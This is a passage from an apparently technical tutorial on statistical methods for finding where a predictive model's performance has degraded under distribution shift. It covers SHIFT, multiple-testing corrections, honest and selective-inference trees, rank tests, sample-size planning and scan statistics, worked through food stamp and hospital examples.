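With τ = 0.05, cell 4 adds 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.05) = 0.025, while cells 1 to 3 would subtract 0.020, 0.015 and 0.010, so the best group is cell 4 alone. The total for all four cells is −0.020, because the loss gap averages only 0.03 over the whole target. In the earlier variation where cell 3 improved and overall accuracy stayed the same, A* leaves out cell 3, so the improvement there can't hide the problem elsewhere.

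A* maximises the total excess loss, not the average. If cell 3 had a loss gap of 0.06, it would join cell 4 in the group, even though the model got only slightly worse on cell 3. When a model has deteriorated almost everywhere, A* is therefore very large.

The true losses are unknown, so Singh and colleagues fit a model of the outcome in each domain and convert the predicted probabilities into expected losses, R̂_P(x) and R̂_Q(x). The candidate group, Â, contains the cases where the estimated gap exceeds τ. Alternatively, one can fit a single regression on the target cases to predict how far each case's actual loss exceeds R̂_P(x) + τ, and keep the cases with positive predictions. Neither formula contains ε, so the analyst must check separately that the group is large enough.

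### Testing it on other cases

Some of the estimated gaps above τ will be noise, as in the leaves of a tree. SHIFT therefore chooses the group on one part of the data and tests it on another:

1. Split the cases from each domain in half.
2. On one half, fit the outcome models and the density ratio, and find Â.
3. On the other half, take the target cases in  and average their actual loss minus R̂_P(x).
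4. Use the source cases in that half to correct this average for errors in R̂_P.
5. Subtract τ, and test whether the result is greater than zero.

If the null hypothesis holds for every group, it holds for Â, so testing only Â does not raise the rate of false rejections. A bad choice of Â only reduces the test's power.

The correction in step 4 is needed because step 3 compares observed losses with predicted ones. We can observe how often the model errs on target households, but not how often it would have erred on the same households under the source state's rules. Suppose R̂_P is 0.15 in cell 4, where the true value is 0.20. The estimated loss gap is then 0.35, which is 0.05 too large because R̂_P is too low.

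Collecting more data may not solve this. Singh, Xia and colleagues point out in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that the errors of machine learning models typically shrink more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which the standard error of an average shrinks. In a large sample, a model's error can therefore exceed the noise and cause a false rejection.

The held-out source households reveal the mistake. The model errs on 20% of those in cell 4, where R̂_P predicted 15%, so we subtract 0.05 and get back to 0.30. If the group covers many covariate values, we weight the source cases by the density ratio so that they resemble the target cases in the group:

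corrected outcome part = (mean of ℓ − R̂_P(X) over target cases in Â) − (weighted mean of ℓ − R̂_P(X) over source cases in Â),

where ℓ is a case's actual loss. An error in the weights now matters only where R̂_P is also wrong. If R̂_P is off by 5 points and the weights by 10%, the remaining bias is at most about half a point. The product of the two errors has to shrink faster than 1/√n, which is the same kind of condition as for the flow-matching test.

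In a simulation where only the covariates shifted, the uncorrected test wrongly detected a change in the relationship, while the corrected test kept its false rejection rate at the intended 5%. But the correction works only on the common support. Singh and colleagues limit the domain classifier's probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 to prevent enormous weights.

The p-value comes from a bootstrap that gives every case a random weight and recomputes the centred estimate many times. The p-value is the share of these results that exceed the observed one.

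### The tolerance and the minimum group size

Singh and colleagues suggest setting τ to the smallest loss of performance that would matter in practice, which they say might be only one or two percentage points in medicine. This is meant to avoid alarms over negligible changes, because people who get such alarms learn to ignore them. For ε, they recommend a value that puts at least 100 cases in the smallest group, although SHIFT detected some changes in datasets of 500, where 5% is only 25 cases.

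ε and τ have to be interpreted together. With ε = 0.15, cell 4 is too small to count because it makes up only a tenth of the target. If we cannot divide the cells, the smallest eligible group that contains it is cells 3 and 4, with an outcome part of 0.10. The null hypothesis is then false for τ = 0.05 but true for τ = 0.15, even though the error rate rose by 30 points for a tenth of the households.

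SHIFT detects only increases in loss, so it misses changes that leave the loss the same or reduce it. Suppose a model predicts $100 of monthly aid for some kind of household, and the average payment rises from $90 to $110 with the same spread. The mean squared error does not change, so SHIFT would miss the $20 increase.

A higher loss also doesn't mean that a better model exists. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* instead tests whether a historical model is no longer optimal, either for the whole population or for a sub-population that its algorithm discovers. Judged by accuracy, the old food stamp model is still optimal in cell 4. Half of those households now receive food stamps, so predicting "no" would be wrong as often as predicting "yes". SHIFT would still report the cell, which is right if the agency wants to know whose predictions it can no longer rely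 on.

### How well does SHIFT find the group?

Singh and colleagues compared SHIFT with two kernel tests on simulated data with ten covariates and a yes-or-no outcome. The effect of one covariate on the log-odds of the outcome fell from 0.8 to 0.2, but only among the 7.8% of cases where that covariate had extreme values. Overall accuracy fell by half a percentage point, which corresponds to about six points within the affected group.

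They used 8,000 cases per domain in their other simulations but only 2,000 here, because the kernel tests were slow. SHIFT used 400 of these to choose the group and 1,600 to test it. With τ = 0, it detected the change in 56% of the simulated datasets, although an affected group of this size is easy to miss when overall accuracy barely moves. A kernel conditional independence test detected the change in 26%, and a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy in 6%, hardly more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. These estimates are quite uncertain, with intervals of 42% to 70% for SHIFT and 16% to 40% for the conditional independence test. SHIFT also has an advantage because it tests only for a higher loss, while the kernel tests are meant to detect any difference in how the loss is distributed.

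It is harder to tell how well SHIFT recovered the group itself, because Singh and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.7% without defining it. If this is the share of all cases that SHIFT classified correctly as affected or unaffected, it is poor, because calling every case unaffected would score 92.2%. If it is the share of affected cases that SHIFT found, we would also need to know how many unaffected cases SHIFT included. A rough boundary would not be surprising, since only about 31 of the 400 cases from each domain were affected.

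The test can reject even if the group's boundary is inaccurate. Suppose SHIFT had chosen cells 3 and 4 as the group. The outcome part is 0.10, so with τ = 0.05 and enough data the test would reject, even though nothing changed in cell 3. A rejection is evidence that the model got worse by more than τ on average over the chosen group, which may include unaffected people and leave out affected ones.

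### The groups in the insurance and hospital studies

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to two models. One predicts public health insurance coverage and was trained on census data from Nebraska and used in Louisiana. The other predicts readmission within 30 days for patients with heart failure and was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. In both studies, SHIFT rejected the null hypotheses for the outcome part and the covariate part. The table describes one detected group from each study.

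| | Insurance | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Source and target cases | 3,166 and 12,000 | 7,468 and 6,515 |
| Outcome rate, source and target | 19.9% and 40.4% | 12.4% and 18.5% |
| Overall fall in accuracy | 13.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Tolerance τ | 5 points | 2 points |
| Minimum share ε | 5% | 5% |
| Test that found the group | Outcome part | Covariate part |
| Group's share of the target | 50.6% | 41.8% |
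| Fall in accuracy in the group | 19.4 points | 15.4 points |

They describe the people affected in the insurance study as unemployed or having parents outside the labour force. This is plausible, because health insurance in the United States is tied to employment. But the group covers half of Louisiana's sample, so it is not a narrow region, and its fall in accuracy is not much larger than the overall one. The rejection also gives little evidence that the problem is local, because the whole population would violate the null hypothesis if more than five of the 13.7 points came from the changed relationship.

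The description of the group is also only approximate. SHIFT defines the group by a threshold on the difference between two fitted models, and Singh and colleagues then fit short if-then rules to summarise who is in it. The p-value applies to the original group rather than the one the rules describe, so anyone who wants to act on a rule should test that rule on held-out cases.

In the readmission study, the affected patients had many emergency encounters. The choice of loss matters here because accuracy fell by 6.1 points, exactly as much as the readmission rate rose. A model that never predicted readmission would lose the same 6.1 points of accuracy, since each additional readmission would be one more error. If the hospital's model seldom predicts readmission, its loss gap is nearly the same as the regression gap, and the outcome test finds patients who are now readmitted more often, whether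 or not the model ranks their risks well. A loss based on predicted probabilities, such as log loss, would distinguish these cases better.

The group from the covariate test needs even more caution. Suppose half of all households are hard to predict, and this is unrelated to whether they apply online. Online applications rise from 20% in the source to 80% in the target. In the group made up of hard households that apply online and easy ones that apply on paper, the share of hard households then rises from 20% to 80%. The group's average loss rises sharply, although the model is as accurate as before for every kind of household. Singh and colleagues avoid this by first removing covariates that are uncorrelated with the loss, which left 18 of 34 covariates in the insurance study and 20 of 27 in the readmission study. However, a covariate with even a weak correlation can stay in.

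Separating the two parts still helps with diagnosis. Singh and colleagues also examined a classifier of toxic online comments whose accuracy was 1.3 points lower on comments that mention women. The p-value was 0.00 for the covariate part and 0.83 for the outcome part. The affected comments that mention women discussed politics, race and identity more often, which may explain the lower accuracy without any change in what people count as toxic. The p-value of 0.83 does not prove that there was no such change, but it gives no reason to investigate one first.

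### Which variables account for the change?

After a rejection, SHIFT tests whether a change tied to only a few variables could explain the higher loss. For a set of variables s, it imagines a target in which the outcome follows

Q_s(Y | X = x) = Q(Y | X_s = x_s, m_P(X) = m_P(x)),

where x_s contains the values of those variables and m_P(x) is the source rate. In other words, we start from the source rate and correct it for the target using only the variables in s. The null hypothesis is now that this correction explains the change, so that in no sufficiently large group does the actual loss exceed the loss under Q_s by more than τ.

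Suppose the stricter rule excludes car owners, who make up half the households in cell 4. Their rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the rate for the others stays at 0.8. If s contains car ownership, the corrected rates are right and no excess loss remains. If s contains only household size, which we assume is unrelated to car ownership, the corrected rate is 0.5 for everyone in the cell. At that rate, the model would err on half the car owners, but it actually errs on 80% of them. With enough data, the test rejects household size as an explanation.

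SHIFT flags a set of variables as a possible explanation when its test *fails* to reject that set. With only 20 car owners in the data, the test might reject nothing, and household size would be listed alongside car ownership. Less data therefore tends to produce more explanations. In large samples, SHIFT is guaranteed to leave out a correct candidate at most 5% of the time, but the guarantee doesn't limit the number of wrong candidates. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their bias correction reduces the test's power here and is likely to produce more candidates than necessary, which they consider acceptable if one doesn't want to miss a possible fix.

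The correction has to include the source rate. If we used car ownership alone, we would lose all the information that need gives about eligibility, and the predicted rates would change even if the two states had identical rules. But in the original example, where the rate fell for everybody in cell 4, a source rate of 0.8 already identifies the cell, so including it makes any variable an adequate explanation, however irrelevant. An analyst can guard against this by running the test with no variables in s. If the source rate is enough by itself, the change is one of calibration, and there is no reason to attribute it to a particular variable.

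SHIFT works well with plenty of data and a simple change. In a simulation with four covariates, one covariate's weight fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and another's from 0.5 to 0.4. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.9%. SHIFT flagged only the covariate with the large change, as it should with a tolerance of five points. Its tests rejected the other covariates almost every time with as few as 2,000 cases.

The insurance study is less clear. Singh and colleagues divided the covariates into five categories, and SHIFT flagged demographics as an explanation of both parts of the change. TE-VIM, an older measure of variable importance, flagged only employment. SHIFT also described the affected group by employment, which does not contradict its explanation, because the variables that distinguish the group need not be the ones that account for the change. But the demographic category contains 15 of the 34 covariates,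 and a large set is harder to reject as an explanation because it can correct the source rate in more ways than a small one.

In the readmission study, SHIFT flagged the number of emergency encounters for both parts of the change. This made Singh and colleagues suspect the variable itself, and they found the difference in extraction mentioned earlier. After they corrected it, the covariate test was no longer significant.

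Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* how a recording fault can look like a changed relationship. Their model predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. In one simulated failure, half the users' activity counts become zero because the system cannot match them to their listening records. Many users with a recorded count of zero are still active and unlikely to leave, so the relationship between *recorded* activity and leaving changes even though the relationship with real activity does not. Reweighting the old data to match the new counts assumes that the recorded relationship is stable. The reweighted estimate of the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 when they assumed that the score had not changed.

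Requiring evidence to include a variable, rather than to exclude it, would produce a shorter list. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the source model fixed and learn a correction from the target cases, using as few variables as possible. They argue that fitting a separate model in each domain and subtracting one from the other accumulates errors, so the difference may seem to depend on many variables when only a few are involved in the change. They give each variable a *knockoff*, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other variables but no further connection to the outcome. They select a variable only if it contributes clearly more to the correction than its knockoff does, which limits the expected share of false selections.

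With scarce data, this method tends to select too few variables, and SHIFT too many. In medical records, it found that respiratory failure became less strongly associated with COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared. Its guarantee depends on knockoffs that accurately imitate the covariates, and it looks for changes in the outcome whether or not they worsen the model's performance. It also identifies variables rather than groups of people, so an analyst would still need something like SHIFT's group search to find out whom the model now fails.

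## How can many regions be searched without reporting false ones?

SHIFT tests only one group, so it can raise at most one false alarm. An agency may instead want a list of every kind of household for which the relationship changed. Suppose it divides its households into 50 separate regions and tests each one at the 5% level. If nothing changed anywhere, it will get 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.92.

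Testing only the region that looks worst doesn't avoid the problem, because the agency has to look at all 50 gaps to find that region. Its gap also tends to overstate the true difference, as does the largest difference among the leaves of a tree. If every region has 100 labelled households from each state and a true rate of 0.5 in both, each gap has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The largest of the 50, ignoring its sign, then averages about 18 points, even though every true gap is zero.

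Real changes that are reported also look larger than they are. If the rate in one region fell by 10 points, an ordinary test would detect the fall in about 29% of samples, and the observed fall in those samples would average 18 points. An observed fall of 10 points would not be significant, so the agency would not report it. *Discovering Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes the same bias in regression trees, where it disappears only slowly as the sample grows.

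### A list fixed in advance

If the agency writes down its regions before it looks at any outcomes, it only has to make the individual tests stricter. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 regions needs a p-value of at most 0.001. The probability of reporting even one false region is then at most 5%, however the regions overlap. The stricter tests have less power, because an estimated gap must exceed 3.29 standard errors instead of 1.96. This lowers the chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points from 81% to 32%.

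The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is more lenient than Bonferroni. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest l for which the l-th p-value is at most lα/N, and reports the l regions with the smallest p-values. Suppose α = 0.05 and the five smallest of the 50 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0034, 0.0039 and 0.012, with the rest larger than 0.05. The limits for the first five are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005. Benjamini-Hochberg reports the first four regions, while Bonferroni reports only the first. The third region is reported even though its p-value is above its limit, because the fourth p-value is below its limit.

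This procedure keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported regions in which nothing changed, at or below α. The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. The rate is an average over repeated studies, so the share of false regions in a particular list can exceed α. Each false region also counts equally, whether it contains half the population or a tiny fraction of it.

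Neither correction helps if the list of regions is badly chosen. If a new rule affects only half the households in a region, the gap in that region is half as large as it would be if the rule affected all of them, and a stricter test is more likely to miss it.

### Choosing the regions on other data

A tree can find regions that nobody thought to list, but it uses the outcomes to choose which regions get tested. In *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Athey and Imbens (2015) build the tree on one sample and estimate the effect in each leaf on another, which they call *honest* estimation. Because the second sample did not influence the cuts, the estimates in the leaves are not exaggerated, and ordinary tests and confidence intervals are valid.

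Many older subgroup searches use the same data to form subgroups and to estimate effects within them. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) lists several that use pruning, cross-validation or resampling to control the tree's complexity. A smaller tree has fewer chances for error, but its leaf estimates still come from the outcomes used to form the leaves.

An honest tree, which chooses its leaves on one half of the data and tests them on the other, must correct only for the number of final leaves, not for every region it considered. With eight leaves, Bonferroni sets a threshold of 2.73 standard errors. But halving the data makes each standard error 1.41 times as large, so this threshold is equivalent to 3.87 standard errors on the full data. Bonferroni would be that strict for a fixed list of about 450 regions tested on the full data. Splitting therefore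 makes sense for a tree that searches thousands of possible regions, but not for an agency with 50 sensible regions already in mind.

In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2015) answer the criticism that splitting "wastes" half the data. They find that forests of honest trees can predict more accurately than standard forests. Each tree can split the data differently, so a case that helps place the cuts in one tree can help estimate effects in another. A forest is less useful to someone who wants a readable rule, because it doesn't provide a single set of leaves.

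### Correcting for the tree's own search

*Selective inference* uses all the data for both tasks and corrects the p-value for the search. Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021), in *Tree-Values*, do this for ordinary regression trees. To compare the mean outcomes of two leaves that come from the same cut, they ask which other values of the difference would have led the tree to make the same cuts:

1. Record the observed difference between the two leaves.
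2. Imagine changing this difference by moving all the outcomes in each leaf up or down together, while keeping the rest of the data fixed.
3. Find all the differences for which the algorithm would still produce these two leaves.
4. Compute the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to those differences.

In one example, the observed difference was −14.9. The tree would have produced the same leaves for any difference between −19.8 and −1.8 or between 0.9 and 34.9. A difference of zero would have led to other leaves, so nobody would have tested this pair. An ordinary test doesn't account for this. It compares −14.9 with the full normal distribution, where values near zero are the most common, so the observed difference looks more surprising than it is.

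Neufeld and colleagues simulated 200 cases with ten covariates and a true tree three levels deep. The table shows how often 95% intervals for the difference between two leaves contained the true value.

| Level of the cut | Ordinary intervals | Sample splitting | Selective intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 41.0% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 92.1% | 95.0% |

The figures for sample splitting slightly understate its performance. The simulation defines the true value as an average over all the cases in a leaf, including those used to build the tree, while the split intervals estimate the average for the held-out cases and have the right coverage for it. The more important drawback of splitting in this comparison is that a tree built on half the data found fewer of the true cuts.

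Selective intervals can be extremely wide, especially deep in the tree. This happens when a small change in the data would have produced different leaves, because the observed difference then lies close to the edge of the permitted range and is compatible with a very wide range of true values.

Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees*, reduce this problem by adding random noise to the score of every possible cut before choosing the best. With noise, every value of the difference is compatible with the observed tree, though some make it less likely. The analyst can calculate how much less likely because the distribution of the noise is known. In 500 simulations with 200 cases, the resulting 90% intervals had the right coverage and were much shorter than those of Neufeld and colleagues. With the smallest amount of noise, the tree predicted about as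 well as an ordinary one. A form of data splitting with similar accuracy gave intervals nearly twice as wide. The method also limits the expected share of leaves whose intervals miss the true value to 10%. But two analysts with the same data can get different trees.

These methods are harder to apply to a change between domains. Both assume normally distributed outcomes, and the basic version of *Tree-Values* also assumes a known variance. Both compare mean outcomes between leaves, not the gap between source and target within a leaf. Two later papers each remove part of the difficulty. *Classification Trees with Valid Inference via the Exponential Mechanism* (2025) covers categorical outcomes, again by randomising the cuts, but its intervals are for the outcome rates in the leaves. *Selective inference for pruned interaction trees with known unequal variances* (2026) tests whether a treatment's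 effect differs across a cut. Replacing the treatment with the domain turns this into a test of whether the regression gap differs across the cut. But the method is designed for randomised trials, which have no covariate shift. It also requires known variances, and the analyst must choose in advance which position in the tree to test. If the finished tree has no cut there, the method gives no result. For a yes-or-no outcome and two domains with different covariates, sample splitting remains the simpler choice.

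### The largest gap over all regions

Another approach is to find out how large the largest gap tends to be when nothing changed. The analyst computes the standardised gap in every region. Then they reassign the domain labels at random, repeat the whole search and record the largest gap. After many repetitions, they report every region in the real data whose gap exceeds 95% of these largest gaps.

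The probability of reporting any false region is then about 5%, as with Bonferroni, but this approach accounts for overlap between regions. For 50 separate regions of reasonable size, the critical value is about 3.28 standard errors, almost the same as Bonferroni's 3.29. If the 50 regions contained nearly the same households, the critical value would be close to 1.96. The method therefore suits trees and rule lists, which consider many regions that differ by only a few cases.

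The shuffling has to preserve the covariate shift. Free shuffling would remove it, as it would in the method of Lim and colleagues. If there are a few cells, one can preserve the shift by shuffling labels only among households in the same cell. If the covariates are continuous, one can use the local bootstrap of Yan and colleagues, though it is only approximately valid.

Shuffling also takes a lot of computation, because each shuffle repeats the entire search. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025) explain in *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* that a p-value as low as 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles, and that stricter levels require far more. A level of 0.001 requires at least 999.

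### Ranking a model's errors within each region

Ali, Cauchois and Duchi (2021), in *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model*, combine a fixed list of regions with a test that makes almost no assumptions about the model or the data. They look for regions where a model's errors have grown. The method needs labelled source cases that were not used to train the model, labelled target cases, and a score for the size of each error, such as the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome. It works as follows:

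1. For each target case j in a region R, count the source cases in R whose error is no larger. Add one, and divide by the number of source cases in R plus one. Call the result π_j. Break ties at random.
2. Combine the target cases in the region into a single p-value, π(R) = 2 × the average of (1 − π_j).
3. Sort the p-values of the N regions. If the regions are disjoint, apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with the usual limits lα/N.
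4. If they overlap, divide those limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 4.5 for 50 regions.

If nothing changed in the region, a target case is equally likely to have any rank among the source cases, so π_j is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is the conformal ranking from drift localisation, applied separately in each region. If the model got worse, the target errors rank high and 1 − π_j is small. The false discovery rate over the regions is at most α, whatever the model and the distribution of the data. The method can also use incomplete outcomes. If the agency knows only that a payment was between $100 and $200, it can score the smallest error compatible with that range, as long as it does the same in both domains.

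The weak point is the factor of 2 in step 2. The ranks in a region are not independent because they are all computed against the same source cases. An average of dependent p-values isn't always a valid p-value, but twice the average is, however strongly they depend on each other. The doubling makes real changes much harder to detect. To reject a single region at the 5% level, the average of 1 − π_j must be at most 0.025, so the target errors in that region must, on average, be larger than about 97.5% of the source errors.

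In cell 4, the food stamp model's error rate rises from 20% to 50%. A target household that the model gets wrong ties with the worst 20% of source households, so its 1 − π_j averages 0.1. A household that it gets right ties with the other 80%, so its 1 − π_j averages 0.6. The model gets half the target households wrong, so the overall average is 0.35 and the p-value is 0.70. More labels do not help, because they only bring the p-value closer to 0.70.

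When each prediction is either right or wrong, the p-value approaches one minus the rise in the error rate. So the error rate in a single region would have to rise by 95 percentage points for the method to detect the change reliably at the 5% level. If the error scores are normally distributed, their mean would have to rise by about 2.8 standard deviations.

A *rank-sum test* uses the same ranks much more efficiently. Instead of doubling the average, it compares the average with the values it would take if nothing had changed. With n source and m target cases in the region, those values centre on one half with a standard deviation of

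√((n + m + 1) / (12nm)).

With 250 source and 100 target households in cell 4, the standard deviation is 0.034. The observed average of 0.35 is 4.4 standard deviations below one half, which gives a p-value of about 0.000006 instead of 0.70. Even with 25 households from each state, the expected average would be low enough to reject at the 5% level. The rank-sum test is valid under the same assumptions, and its p-values for disjoint regions are also independent, so using them in step 3 keeps the guarantee on the false discovery rate.

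Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their detection algorithm can lose power because it is conservative. All their experiments use their other algorithm, a scan statistic that looks for the single worst region, so they don't show how often the detection algorithm finds real changes.

### Covariate shift inside a region

A second problem, which the rank-sum test does not solve, is that the method of Ali and colleagues can respond to covariate shift alone. Its null hypothesis is that the *joint* distribution of covariates and outcome within the region is the same in both domains, so a change in the covariate distribution there is enough to violate it. An ordinary two-sample test on covariates and outcomes has the same problem.

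Suppose the rate in cell 4 had stayed at 0.8 and the agency tested cells 3 and 4 as one region. The change in the mix of the two cells would still raise the region's error rate from 30% to 33%, the covariate part from the SHIFT example. With about 1,600 households from each state in the region, the rank-sum test would falsely report the region roughly half the time. The original p-value would be about 0.97, so the conservative method avoids this mistake only because it detects almost nothing.

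The false discovery guarantee therefore applies to changes in the model's errors, whether they come from covariate shift or from a change in the relationship between outcome and covariates. That may be enough for an agency deciding where to check its predictions. To attribute a change to the relationship, the agency must remove the covariate shift within each region, for example with weighted ranks like those of Hu and Lei, whose reliability depends on how well the weights are estimated.

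Smaller regions also help, and Wager and Athey describe a kind of honest tree that could produce them. The tree chooses its cuts to predict who received the treatment, without using the outcomes. With domains in place of treatments, it groups cases that are about equally likely to come from the target. If that probability is exactly the same throughout a leaf, the covariates in the leaf have the same distribution in both domains, so a rank-sum test there responds only to conditional shift. All the outcomes can be used for testing because none of them influenced the cuts. But the cuts are based on covariate shift, not on changes in the relationship between outcome and covariates, so a leaf may contain both affected and unaffected households.

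### One reference sample for many comparisons

Sometimes many comparisons have to share the same source cases. Suppose ten hospitals use one model, and we want to know in which of them it has become worse for patients over 70. Every hospital's p-value depends on the same older patients from the source. If the model's errors on those patients happen to be unusually small, it will seem to have become worse at all ten hospitals. We could give each hospital its own tenth of the source sample, but the tests would then have little power.

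Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen use the whole reference sample in every comparison. For each group, they choose a quantile of the scores in advance, such as the median, and find how high it ranks among the reference scores. The p-value is the fraction of possible orderings in which it would rank at least that high. Suppose there are five reference scores and three in the group, and the group's median is above all five. There are 56 ways to choose which three of the eight ranked scores belong to the group. In six of them, the group has the two highest scores, which puts its median above the whole reference sample, so the p-value is 6/56, or 0.107.

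These p-values depend on each other only in the positive way that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows, so the procedure controls the false discovery rate without the extra division for overlapping regions. The proof of this requires separate, independent groups and scores without ties, so a yes-or-no error would need a little random noise to break ties.

In simulations with 100 reference cases and 20 to 200 groups of 30 to 50 cases, the false discovery rate stayed close to its theoretical limit. With 50 groups and normal data, the method had about as much power as a test that assumed normality and used the true variance. With heavy-tailed data, it had much more power than a t-test. Power also depended on the choice of quantile. When two distributions had the same median but different spreads, comparing their 80th percentiles worked much better than a rank-sum test, while comparing their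 medians had little power.

They also applied the method to 844 patients with chronic hepatitis C, some of whom had received peginterferon. They wanted to find groups in which the treatment affected platelet counts more than it did in a reference group, men aged 40 to 49 with a body mass index of 25 to 29.9. They ranked each treated patient's count among the counts of untreated patients in the same group, then compared these ranks with those in the reference group. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the method selected one of the 25 other groups using the lower quartile, three using the median and six using the upper quartile.

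If the untreated patients are the source and the treated patients are the target, this resembles a search for regions of conditional shift. But it finds regions that changed more than the reference region did, so it would miss a change that was the same everywhere. The guarantee also treats the untreated patients' counts as fixed. The study kept groups with as few as two untreated patients, and a group with only two can differ from the reference simply because those two were unusual. The selected groups are therefore not guaranteed to have larger treatment effects in the wider population.

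A second application compared weekly working hours in 157 groups, defined by sex, race, education and age, with those of 100 white women aged 25 to 39 with some college education. With the false discovery rate limited to 5% for each quartile separately, the procedure found longer hours in 49 groups for at least one of the three quartiles, and 39 of these were groups of men. The false discovery rate for the combined list can exceed 5%, but running the procedure at a third of 5% for each quartile would keep it at or below 5%.

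## How small a region or change can these methods find?

Stricter tests produce fewer false regions, but they need more labelled cases to detect a real one. An analyst can estimate the number of cases needed before collecting them.

### Labels for a single region

In cell 4, the food stamp rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two rates with equal numbers of cases:

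n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of labelled cases needed in the region from each domain, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. So n = 7.85 × 0.41/0.09, or about 36. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives 39.

Only a tenth of target households are in cell 4, so the agency needs to label about 360 randomly chosen target households to get 36 in that cell on average. To be 95% sure of getting at least 36, it needs to label about 470.

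If the agency tests 100 regions with a Bonferroni correction, z₁ rises to 3.48. The last column of the table shows the smallest region in which 1,000 randomly sampled target labels would give 80% power, if the source has as many labels in that region as the target does.

| Change in rate | Regions tested | Labels in the region, per domain | Random target labels for cell 4 | Smallest region with 1,000 target labels |
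|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 360 | 4% of the target |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 100 | 86 | 860 | 9% |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 1 | 290 | 2,900 | 29% |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 100 | 690 | 6,900 | 69% |

The size of the change matters most. As Hickey and colleagues point out, halving the difference quadruples the number of cases needed. Halving the region's share of the target only doubles the number of random labels needed. The number of regions matters least, since going from 100 to 10,000 regions raises the number of labels needed for the larger change from 86 to about 133.

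Extra source data reduces the number of target labels needed, but even with unlimited source labels the agency would need about 22 in cell 4, or about 220 if they were sampled at random across all cells.

The agency usually knows a household's covariates before its outcome, so it could look up outcomes only for households in cell 4. It would then need 36 target labels instead of 360, but it has to suspect cell 4 first. It may be able to identify the cell from a small random sample, and can then test it on new labels from that cell without correcting for multiple testing across the other regions.

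The search tends to exaggerate the gap it finds in the first step, so the agency should not plan the second step around that gap. Suppose the first sample suggested a rate of 0.5 but the true rate is 0.6. With 36 labels per domain, the power would be only 47%, and the agency would need 79 per domain instead. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

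### The scan statistic

Bonferroni requires a list of regions. The second algorithm of Ali and colleagues, a *scan statistic*, searches a whole family of regions, such as every range of need scores, for the one where a model's errors grew most. It has five steps:

1. For each target case, find the share of source cases whose error is no larger.
2. Convert this share to a z-score, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96.
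3. For every region, add up the z-scores of its m target cases and divide by √m.
4. Subtract a penalty, Cσ√(d log(en/m)), that is larger for small regions.
5. Report the region with the highest result.

In the penalty, n is the total number of target cases, σ is the standard deviation of the z-scores, e is 2.718, and C is a constant. The *VC dimension*, d, measures the complexity of the family of regions. It is the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. For ranges of a single covariate, d is 2, because no range contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. For rules that set a lower and an upper limit on each of p covariates, d is 2p.

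The penalty is needed because there are many more small regions than large ones, so chance raises the highest score among small regions more. Suppose the candidates are 1,000 single households and the whole sample, and every household's z-score has risen by 0.08 on average. The whole sample scores about 2.5, but the highest single household scores about 3.2 from noise alone. With C = 1, the penalty is 3.8 for a single household and 1.4 for the whole sample, so the whole sample scores higher after the penalty.

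Ali and colleagues applied the scan to weekly COVID-19 forecasts for 3,140 American counties, with regions made up of neighbouring counties. For 16 April 2021, after cases rose suddenly in Michigan, the scan selected the entire state. Selecting the counties with the largest errors instead gave a few in Michigan and others scattered across the country.

The first step causes a problem when some kinds of cases were always hard to predict. The food stamp model already erred on 40% of source households in cells 2 and 3, versus 30% overall, so target households there get high z-scores even though nothing changed. With 1,000 random target households, the expected score before the penalty is 3.3 for cell 4 and 4.7 for cells 2 to 4 together. The larger group also has a smaller penalty, so the scan would tend to report all three cells. Ranking each household only against source households in its own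 cell would fix this, changing the expected scores to 5.3 for cell 4 and 2.1 for the three cells together.

### How much signal the scan needs

Ali and colleagues prove how accurately the scan recovers a region in an idealised model. The z-scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Their mean is μ for the k cases in the changed region and zero for the other n − k. Count the cases that the scan wrongly includes or leaves out, and divide by k. With high probability, the result is at most roughly

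C (σ/μ)² × d log(n/k) / k,

where C is again a constant. The bound is only informative when it is below 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio μ/σ must exceed roughly

√(d log(n/k) / k).

The term d log(n/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of different regions the scan has to check, so it plays the same role as the number of tests in a Bonferroni correction.

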